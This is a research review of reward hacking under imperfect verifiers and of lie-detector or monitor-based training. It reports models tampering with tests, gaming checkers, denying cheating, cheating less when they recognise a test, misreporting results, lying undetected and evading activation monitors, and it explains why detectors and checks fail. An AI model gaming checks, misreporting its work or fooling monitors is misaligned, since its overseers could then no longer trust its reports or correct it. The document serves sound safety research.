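*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows how measured reward can rise while true reward falls, using the share of answers the checker accepts, p, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong, q. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p then rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, measured reward goes up by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%.

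The paper also proves that no one can tell from the training record alone whether this has happened. It compares two worlds with the same checker, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same marks in both, so the model gets the same rewards and learns the same things, and the logs look identical. Telling the two worlds apart requires outside information about which answers are correct.

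### Leaks that models leave alone

A model can be rewarded for wrong answers without learning to seek them out. Zhang trained each of three small models on Python exercises twice, once with the usual few tests per task and once with the much larger extra set. The weaker tests raised the first model's training reward by 8.37 points, but on held-out tasks that model scored only 0.20 points lower than its counterpart trained on the stronger tests. Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

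The models had the opportunity to exploit the weak tests. On tasks where those tests were known to accept incorrect programs, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, against 2.1% on other tasks. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests did not grow during training, even when Zhang doubled the number of steps. The untrained models already made mostly the same mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs from the first model and found that just under half were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits.

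The leak stayed small partly because a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass, so training does not directly favor the wrong one. The wrong programs also had little in common. In the task that leaked most persistently, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had no single trick to repeat.

The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises. In an exploratory analysis, the weak tests did lower the first model's score by 1.6 points on held-out tasks of the leaky kind, but five tasks accounted for most of that gap, and the effect did not clearly repeat in the other models.

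### When one wrong answer passes everywhere

A mistake that works on a single question may be harder to learn than one that works on all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this with a tiny model that multiplied numbers from 2 to 9. For each of the 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate constant.

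Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 47 as the answer to 6 × 8 but rejects it for every other multiplication problem. Whenever the model answers 47 to one of the other problems, training discourages that answer. Because the same weights produce the answers to every problem, 47 also becomes less likely for 6 × 8. If the checker accepts 47 for all 64 problems, there are no rejections to make it less likely.

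Before training, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one sum, training cut this share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer passed on every sum, the share averaged 16% after training, but that average depends heavily on one of ten runs, and in the typical run the share fell slightly. With larger training steps, the model learned to give the shared wrong answer much more often in all ten runs. When Li and colleagues gave each sum its own copy of the model, so that learning on one could not affect another, it no longer mattered whether the sums shared a wrong answer.

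In this analysis, a wrong answer tends to spread when it passes more often than the model's answers do overall. Since the overall pass rate rises as the model learns, a wrong answer can spread early in training and become less common later. Two repairs of equal size can also differ greatly in value. With the larger steps, removing the shared wrong answer left accuracy 38 points higher than removing the same number of scattered ones.

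This could explain why Zhang's models did not exploit the leaks while other models learned to cheat. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually useless on the next task, but tampering with the tests works on every task. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis because they have not measured how widely errors are shared in a full-sized language model.

### Models that can alter the check

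Better tests cannot help if the model can rewrite them. *Countdown-Code* gives models arithmetic puzzles and lets them edit the file that tests their solutions. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reward alone. Khalifa and colleagues then trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before starting the reward training. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, started to cheat within 100 steps of reward training and soon did so in most of their answers. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

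A model that seems to resist tampering with its checker may just not have succeeded yet. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model's early attempts to tamper failed and became rarer, then returned and worked. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the tasks. This happened most readily when honest work earned little reward, much as Becker's account of crime would predict. A low rate of cheating halfway through training is therefore weak evidence about the final rate.

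### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers come closest to perfect verifiers. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check whether the translation is right.

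If the translator of a problem about triangles adds a condition that no triangle can meet, any claim about triangles that meet it is true because there are none. A model can then earn full marks with a one-line proof. A translator can also leave out a necessary condition and make the statement impossible to prove, so even a model that can solve the original problem earns no marks.

Such faults are common in collections of formal problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of which the auditors confirmed by mechanical proof. The faults ranged from empty or unprovable statements to loopholes in the software around the kernel. Automatic translation also introduces errors. In one system that turned a model's answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them, about 15% of the answers that passed were wrong. The kernel can check the steps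 of a formal proof, but a person who wants to trust the proof still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

A checker can also work as written and still test the wrong thing. In one set of logic tasks, models had to find a general rule behind labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their answer gave each example the right label. Some models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

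### How often do frontier models cheat?

Cheating rates for the leading models range from almost zero to well over half, and much of the difference comes from how the models were tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a rate depends on the tasks, the tools the model has and what researchers count as an exploit. A rate also means little unless we know whether the model could see the tests or scoring code.

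In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tools and multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a related model trained without the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, cheated 0.6% of the time. This suggests that the reinforcement learning encouraged cheating, but it is a single comparison within one model family, and all of these models now have successors.

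In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it had given cybersecurity tasks cheated. Most also denied it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In December the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include harmful shortcuts, as when an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

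A model may cheat less if it knows that someone is watching or that someone objects. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often the model cheated on coding problems with no honest solution, with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher gave two newer Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Some prompts began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

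| Model and task | Cheating rate, no added line | Cheating rate, added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% (told not to cheat) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% (told not to cheat) |
| Claude Fable 5.1, tempting shortcut | 57% | 53% (told it is a benchmark) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, tempting shortcut | 34% | 7% (told it is a benchmark) |

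A model told not to cheat may cheat less just because it follows instructions. The line about a benchmark contains no such instruction, so Fable 5.2's large drop looks more like deterrence, or at least like a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If so, tests that a model can recognise will understate how often it cheats elsewhere. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

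On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2's explanations sounded so honest that the cases the grader had marked as cheating at first looked like false alarms. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported some numbers in its solutions.

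## Does training with a lie detector produce honesty or undetected lying?

A lie detector might show whether a model has described its code honestly, which running the code can't do. The detector can use the model's internal activity (the numbers passed between its layers as it writes) as well as its words. Developers could use one in training to penalise lies that human raters miss. But the detector would then affect the model's reward, which the model could increase either by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses.

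### True and false answers to the same question

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes models honest or teaches them to lie undetected. They built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 simulated conversations written by commercial language models. In each one, an assistant has access to several facts and a user asks about one of them. For example, a faulty filter makes an app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the fault, and the false one says everything worked normally. An answer counts as a lie if it directly contradicts the facts in the conversation, so the researchers could count lies without judging what a model intended.

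The detector is a simple statistical classifier that reads the activity in the model's middle layer at the end of an answer. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations. With a lower threshold, it catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. It caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of honest answers, 91% when it flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it flagged over 10%.

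Simulated raters then chose between the true and false answers. They stand in for a scheme with two kinds of rater: a cheap one who prefers lies to the truth, and an expensive one who recognises lies and reviews whatever the detector flags. An undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If two answers are worth R₁ and R₂, the rater chooses the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

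The rater therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper's text gives 5% for the second figure, which doesn't match its formula.)

### Learning from samples and from fixed pairs

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. With GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy writes eight answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the raters' choices scores them against one another. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on fixed pairs of answers, making the one the rater chose more likely relative to the other, without a reward model or new answers. A model trained with GRPO can try lies that aren't in the data and learn from their scores, while the DPO data contain one prewritten lie per question.

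The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were lies. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Lies in the data that the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in 22% of its answers, so GRPO with the strong detector made it more honest. With the weak detector, the model lied in nearly every answer, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. Lying jumped to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, although elsewhere the paper puts this threshold nearer 60% or 70%. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got weaker and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

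Each row of the table is based on only 100 questions, and GPT-4o's labels matched human labels 91% of the time. Sampling or grading error could therefore explain the gap between 8% and 15%, but not the much larger gap between 8% and 93%.

### Why the model lies when the average lie loses

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

When the detector catches 70% of lies, the expected reward for lying is −0.1, well below the reward of 1 for telling the truth. By the compliance inequality, honesty should be the better strategy whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Yet models trained with GRPO still lied when it caught about two-thirds of them.

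The detector catches 70% of the lies in the dataset, but the model can learn to tell different ones. Training reinforces the lies that the detector tends to miss, so the detection rate for the model's own lies falls far below 70%. Lying can therefore increase the model's expected reward even if the average lie in the dataset would still reduce it.

The raters' choices show the same gap between the average lie and the best lie. At 70% detection, they preferred the lie in about 30% of pairs overall, but in 12% when the detector caught it and 73% when it didn't. A model that copied the overall preference would lie in about 30% of its answers, and the DPO models came much closer to that pattern than the GRPO models did. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO may be largely unable to tailor answers to the detector because it trains on only one pair per question.

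A more capable reward model led to more lying. When Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model on the exact value of each answer instead of the raters' choices, the policy became honest only above about 75% detection, compared with about 60% for the standard version. This reward model correctly identified about 35% of undetected lies when the detector caught 88% of lies, and about 55% when the detector caught 70%. With a better detector, the data contain fewer undetected lies to learn from. As detection fell from 88% to 70%, the policy's lying rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model's improvement can't fully explain this increase.

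Expert reviewers could also check answers at random, which would give the model no pattern to exploit. In the main set-up, with a detector that catches 80% of lies, reviewers see about 54,600 of 120,000 answers. If they checked the same number at random, they would catch only about 45% of lies. The average reward for a lie would then be 0.64 by the paper's formula, although the paper prints −0.29. Telling the truth would still bring a higher reward.

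Random checks work less well when lies are rare and reviewers are few. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and a detector trained on only 300 lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful answers. Training and using the detector takes about 18,000 reviews. The same number of random checks would catch 15% of lies, so a lie would earn 1.55 on average, more than the truth. The detector is the better deterrent in this case, provided the model doesn't learn which lies the detector misses.

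### How the KL penalty changes the outcome

The KL penalty had a large effect when the detector was mediocre. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight, β, was below 0.05. As β increased, lying fell towards zero. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, β made much less difference. With DPO and a detector of similar strength, lying stayed below 10% even when β was very low.

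A rough calculation shows how a modest change in β can have such a large effect. If the reward for an undetected lie is 1 higher than for the truth, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of telling an undetected lie by e^(1/β). The table gives the resulting share of undetected lies, assuming the reference model's other answers are all true.

| Undetected lies before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
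|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2% | 99.8% |

Real training may stop before it reaches this optimum, and the reward model only approximates these values. But the calculation suggests that a good detector and a strong penalty can work together, because the detector makes undetected lies rarer at the start and the penalty keeps them from becoming common.

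The penalty protects honesty only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers now train reasoning models with ever lower values of β.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Larger size could make undetected lying less likely, because lies are easier to detect from larger models' internal activity, or more likely, because their reward models may learn a detector's blind spots from fewer examples.

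*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the GRPO-style training on the same dataset with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. Larger models lied undetected less often, at least when the detector caught 80% or more of the lies in the data. At 99% detection, undetected lying fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

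If the detector had caught 99% of the trained model's lies, as it did with the lies in the data, no more than 1% could have gone undetected, so even 14% is high. Grading errors may explain some of the difference, but the trained models' lies were probably much harder to detect than those in the data. The 34% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 study, in which a model of the same size rarely lied once the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

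Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried training detectors on other datasets. These missed no more of the trained model's lies than the original detector did, but they raised many more false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the original detector flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from the largest Qwen model. The detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7 to 14% for Llama and 43 to 67% for Qwen. Among 60,000 honest answers, a 1.9% rate would cause about 1,100 unnecessary reviews, and a 67% rate about 40,000.

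False alarms matter even more if no reviewer corrects them. One version of the scheme skips review and automatically gives every flagged answer the negative reward. This would save 48,600 reviews in a typical case, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it worked almost as well as the full scheme when false alarms were rare. But in Cundy and Gleave's early tests, lying rose again when they set the detector to catch more than 90% of lies. They suggest that penalising honest answers gave the reward model extra information about what the detector flags.

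Detectors usually do worse on more varied lies than on those in DolusChat. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested one detector on nine models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, ranged from 0.68 for a small Qwen model to 0.93 for a newer and larger one. A detector that scored 0.68 with equal error rates would catch 68% of lies and flag 32% of honest answers. Lowering its threshold to catch 90% of lies would make it flag far more honest answers.

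Both DolusChat studies also used simulated raters that judged answers only by whether they were lies and whether the detector had caught them. Real raters also care whether an answer is useful, and they notice some lies without a detector. In DolusChat, the evidence against every lie is in the conversation, so a program that only read the text could spot most of them. A detector that reads internal activity would be more useful when the text contains no evidence of the lie, but neither study tested such cases.

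### Detectors that penalise cheating

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests more directly whether random errors do less harm than systematic ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by tampering with the tests. They penalised answers that a detector flagged as cheating, and ran each version of the experiment ten times.

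With real detectors, most runs still ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. With the 90% version, the average reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

Larger or more frequent penalties also suppressed cheating better, while small or rare ones did not stop it at all. But when the penalty rose with the detector's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs broke down and the model gave only wrong answers. According to Wong and colleagues, Taufeeque and co-authors also found in 2026 that training against a detector can produce either honesty or evasion. The two studies differ on whether a penalty on the reward is enough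 to make a detector misread the model's internal activity. Wong and colleagues found that it was, but only after cheating had already become common.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to build an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, and the model could find the target in a file it had been told not to open. With ordinary training, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to every attempt within ten updates. With a penalty based on its internal activity, it almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98% of the problems honestly.

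One likely reason is that honesty could earn the full reward. The prompt gave a range of numbers, and the target was always the lowest, so the model could learn to find it without the file. In DolusChat, by contrast, an undetected lie always earned twice the reward of the truth. A detector may steer a model away from cheating more easily when an honest strategy earns the same reward.

Fel and colleagues also checked whether the detector still worked after training. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 when training used it only to help set the reward. When training also adjusted the model's internal activity directly to lower the detector's score, accuracy fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A new detector fitted to the trained model scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the information was still there even when the old detector missed it.

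In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used detectors to reduce false claims by a 12-billion-parameter model. The detectors that set the reward read the activity of a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change their output for a given text. The trained model alone made 10% fewer false claims, while the full system, which also flagged doubtful claims and let the model correct them, made 58% fewer. Prasad and colleagues concluded that the desired behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the detectors, but that more training might change this.

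Training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning carries a similar risk. The model may keep misbehaving while its reasoning becomes a less reliable sign of misbehavior.

### When bluffing pays more than trying

In DolusChat, a truthful answer always earns a reward of 1, but in many other tasks an honest attempt can fail and earn nothing. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when this teaches a model to bluff. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. No set of tests can fully confirm the answer "correct", so the model receives the reward for that answer without a check.

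Let the unchecked answer pay b and a confirmed bug pay r, and let p be the chance that the model's attempt to show a bug succeeds. On a buggy program, the bluff "correct" always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore survive if

pr / b > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven set-ups covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. The model ended up mostly bluffing in most runs that started well below 1, but in none that started above 1. The rule may also help explain why Wong and colleagues saw less cheating on easier problems, where honest attempts succeed more often. Without a detector, 60% of their runs on an easy set ended in cheating, compared with all runs on a hard set.

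Some runs that started just below 1 recovered because the model got better at the task and p rose. Whether a model ends up honest then depends on whether it improves before bluffing spreads too far. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at the model's original success rate, whether or not they were right. The average reward was the same at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement as the checker did. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five models trained with the checker stayed honest or became honest again, while all nine trained with the lottery ended up bluffing.

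Models can also start to bluff before they become honest. Training rightly reinforces the answer "correct" on correct programs, but this also makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call the strength of this effect κ and show that a training step increases honesty only if pr/b exceeds 1 + κ, where p now gives more weight to problems on which the model still varies its answer. κ is large at first and shrinks as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs. In logic puzzles with a ratio just above 1, honesty dipped from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to at least 94%. On code, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended, so an early measurement would have been misleading.

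Raising the reward for honest answers helps only up to a point. With pr/b at 3, two code models more often labelled correct programs as buggy after training, and the share they labelled correct fell from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other. With pr/b at 2, training hardly changed these shares.

Training a model with a generous reward first can keep it honest under a stricter one later. On harder logic puzzles, the model's success rate was 0.66, and the rewards gave a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. Bottman and Oblomkov then added a first stage that rewarded only verified answers, which raised the success rate to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07. When they went on to train the model with the original rewards, honesty stayed at or above 67% in all three runs. The models in these experiments had at most 3.8 billion parameters,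 and many of the measured thresholds come from one or two runs.

The bluffing models still represented the truth internally. When comparing pairs of claims, a detector fitted before training could tell the true one from the false one with 92 to 99% accuracy, but at its original threshold it missed 55 to 98% of the false claims. Cundy and Gleave saw something similar in the model that lied in 93% of its answers. Many of its lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms.

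## Which changes to enforcement push agents towards the rules?

An agent exploits a blind spot in enforcement only if the blind spot exists, the agent can find it, and breaking the rules there benefits the agent more than complying. Remedies differ in which of these conditions they change, and each has a drawback.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Tested on agents that kept adapting? |
|---|---|---|---|
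| Unpredictable tests | what the agent knows | luck decides who gets caught | barely |
| Occasional trusted checks | the gap, on some training steps | a reliable check on 10 to 50% of steps | yes |
| Audit correction | the payoff from wrong answers that pass | reliable marks for a sample of accepted answers | yes, on one small model |
| Audits before training | nothing directly, but they locate gaps | test cases of known quality | yes |
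| Repairing graders | the gap | work on each task | mostly not |
| Retraining a judging model | the gap | possible rejection of correct answers | yes, but only one round of repair |
| Tracking tests | nothing directly, but they give warning | human ratings and false alarms | partly |
| Easier honest work | the payoff from compliance | less practice on hard tasks | yes |

Few studies have tested remedies on agents that were still learning. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

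### Hiding what will be tested

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school tests with speed traps. If the police can watch only a few roads, keeping those roads secret may make the risk on every road too small to deter anyone. Announcing them at least slows drivers down there. With more police or larger fines, secrecy can slow drivers down everywhere.

Suppose again that there are ten kinds of violation. A violation earns the agent 2 if missed and −1 if caught, while compliance earns 1, so the agent complies when the chance of getting caught is above one third. An inspector can check for only three or four of the ten kinds, but always catches violations of those kinds.

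| Kinds checked | If announced, the agent complies on | If hidden, a violation earns on average | If hidden, the agent complies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3 kinds | 1.1 | none |
| 4 of 10 | 4 kinds | 0.8 | all 10 |

One extra check therefore reverses the best policy. The best policy also depends on the agents. If a successful violation were worth 4 to some of them, they would comply only above a 60% chance of getting caught, and four hidden checks would not deter them at all. Hiding the checks would then produce more compliance overall only if more than 40% of agents were of the original kind, whom four hidden checks do deter. Lazear similarly concludes that pupils who find learning difficult do better when they know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard suits more able pupils.

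Secrecy can also stop an agent from neglecting part of a job. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. If the employer announces how it will reward each task, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. A risk-averse worker who doesn't know which task will bring the larger reward will divide the effort more evenly as insurance.

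For example, suppose a worker could earn £120 by spending the whole week on the easier task or £100 by spending it on the harder one. At the end of the week, the employer will toss a coin to decide which one task to pay for. If the worker values money by its square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, the best plan is to spend about 55% of the week on the easier task. The worker then earns about £65 or £45, depending on the coin. The employer gets both tasks done but may have to pay more to compensate for the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which the more even effort is worth the extra pay, and some under which secrecy leaves the employer no worse off for not knowing which task the worker finds easier.

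A worker who cared only about average pay would ignore the coin and spend the whole week on the easier task. Training by reward mostly pushes a model to raise its average reward, so this second argument for secrecy probably doesn't apply to language models. The speed-trap argument does apply, because it relies on a higher average chance of getting caught.

In training, secrecy means choosing new checks each time, because a model can learn from its rewards what a fixed set of hidden tests misses. Some experimental evidence supports unpredictability. The models that Egashira and colleagues trained did not exploit the word "python" when it earned the reward only half the time. But both economic arguments are theoretical, and neither shows what happens when agents try thousands of times. With unpredictable tests, one offender can be punished while another who did the same thing is not, even though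 each check is as accurate as before.

### Trusted checks on some steps

Developers who have a reliable check that is too slow or expensive to run on every answer can use it on some training steps and a cheaper verifier on the rest. When Egashira and colleagues tried this, the result depended on how much harm the cheaper verifier did alone. When its errors only made progress level off, a perfect check on one step in ten mostly solved the problem, and the models learned more slowly but kept improving. When its errors made accuracy collapse, a perfect check on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect check on every second step.

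A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the imperfect verifier accepts any answer with a certain trigger, and these answers are always wrong. If the perfect check runs on one step in ten, such an answer earns 0.9 on average, so honest work earns more only once the model gets more than 90% of its sums right. If the perfect check runs on every second step, that threshold falls to 50%.

Even when the checks protected accuracy, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The untrusted verifier then gave nearly every answer full marks, so nearly all the useful learning came from the trusted steps. Keeping the trigger does little harm if it is a stray word, but it would matter if the trigger were itself a violation, such as flattery or an invented source.

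Each step used 256 answers and training lasted 500 steps, so the two schedules needed 12,800 and 64,000 perfect checks. A real trusted check would make some mistakes. The method also assumes that the model cannot detect which check is running. If it could, it might learn to behave well only on the trusted steps.

### Correcting training with audits

An imperfect verifier's marks cannot show which accepted answers are wrong, so *Verifier Errors in RLVR* adds audits, in which a reliable source checks some of the accepted answers. Training then lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the audits find.

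Directly making accepted wrong answers rarer can also make correct answers rarer, because the same weights produce both. The correction avoids this by leaving out any change that would alter how fast the pass rate rises, where the pass rate is the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted wrong ones. Any reduction it makes in the share of accepted wrong answers must therefore increase the share of correct ones by the same amount.

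Let g be the change in the model's weights that raises the pass rate fastest, and w the change that raises the share of audited wrong answers fastest. The correction added to each training step is

−λ × [w − (w·g / g·g) × g]

where λ sets its strength. Suppose the model has only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), and the audits have found every kind of wrong answer that passes. Ordinary training raises the pass rate at a speed of 1, with 0.6 of that coming from wrong answers and 0.4 from correct ones. With λ = 1, the correction is (0, −0.8). The pass rate still rises at a speed of 1, but wrong answers now fall at 0.04 and correct ones rise at 1.04. If λ were below about 0.94, wrong answers would keep growing, only more slowly.

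The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The verifier must never reject a correct answer, or the pass rate would no longer equal the sum of the two shares. The audits must cover all the model's errors that the verifier accepts, and the correction must stay strong enough as training continues. The proof also assumes that training is a smooth process with exact measurements, but real training moves in steps and estimates each change from a sample.

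The paper tested the correction with a half-billion-parameter model on its digit-replacement task, where the verifier checks only the ending. The prompts included a hint with the right ending and the wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. When trained without audits, the model passed on 99.4% of new prompts but was correct on only 2.2%. It was correct on 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited during training, and on 95.2% when a quarter were.

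Auditing a quarter may have worked so well because the hint gave the model one obvious way to cheat, which a sample is enough to reveal. A sample would reveal much less if every wrong answer were different, as in Zhang's programming exercises. Auditors can also mark correct answers wrong, and training then discourages those answers. A KL penalty needs no audits, but it does not distinguish correct answers from accepted errors.

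### Finding faults before training

Audits can also happen before training, when faults are easier to fix. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures a checker's selection error, the chance that it gives the higher score to the worse of two answers. A tie counts as half an error.

One checker tests whether the features cited in an explanation are enough to determine an access decision. If three features matter, an explanation that cites only two of them has a true reward of 0.8, while one that cites all three plus five irrelevant ones has a true reward of about 0.55. The checker scores the second explanation higher, which is a selection error. If the first explanation cited all three, both would get the full score and the tie would count as half an error.

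| Checker | Selection error |
|---|---|
| Whether the decision is right | 0.504 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 |
| Exact reward, misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 |
| Recall only | 0.132 |
| Access rules with one important rule missing | 0.042 |

A checker that looks only at the decision ranks explanations no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. Yet in training it did less harm than the checker that rewarded padding, because it gave nearly every answer the same score and the model learned little from it. The audit therefore also needs to measure whether the checker tends to be too generous or too harsh, and how often all answers earn the same reward in a short trial run. Together these predicted the kind of failure but not the amount of damage, which varied too much between repeats.

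The audit requires no training, but it does require knowing which answer in each pair is better. A program could work that out for access rules. For essays or medical advice, people would have to judge the pairs, and their mistakes would carry over into the audit.

Selection error describes only the checker, so it cannot show which fault a particular model will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) audited both the judging model and the policy by multiplying how often the policy produced a pattern by how often the judging model wrongly accepted it. If the policy produces a pattern in 4% of answers and the judging model accepts it 60% of the time, the pattern earns about six rewards, on average, in a batch of 256 answers. A pattern that the policy produces in only 0.3% of answers earns less than one, even if the judging model accepts it 90% of the time.

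They tested this with seven judging models and 14 patterns, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest combined score. In only six of them was it also the pattern the judging model accepted most often. Measuring how often the policy produced each pattern took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the answers in one training run.

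The untrained policy almost never produced these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues had to put them into its earlier training examples. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and worked only on mathematics. The audit covers only patterns that someone has thought to list, and it predicts the first exploit better than later ones. In several runs, the policy later switched from the first exploit to one that the judging model accepted more often.

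### Repairing the detector

Fixing one fault can lead an agent to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked in each. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judging model accepted most often. The policy had been exploiting a different pattern, and it did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited. Exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with another pattern. These last two runs show displacement clearly, but they are too few to show how common it is.

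Broader repairs work better, at least against models that are not learning from them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models the same tasks before and after hardening the graders. The original set-up followed common practice and left checking scripts and other useful files where the models could access them. In a task that required searching a log for certain records, OpenAI's o3 found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two steps, instead of the roughly eight that honest work took. The hardened version removed that file, limited access to others, checked intermediate steps and applied stricter rules to the output.

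Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the stricter rules did not reject much honest work. Tighter protection of the grader and reduced file access were the most effective changes, each cutting cheating by roughly 40% on its own. The cheating rates count only kinds of exploit that the benchmark's logs can identify. A manual check of 50 apparently honest runs found no missed cheating, but a sample that small could easily miss something rare. Nobody then trained the models against the hardened graders, so the result doesn't show how long the improvement would last.

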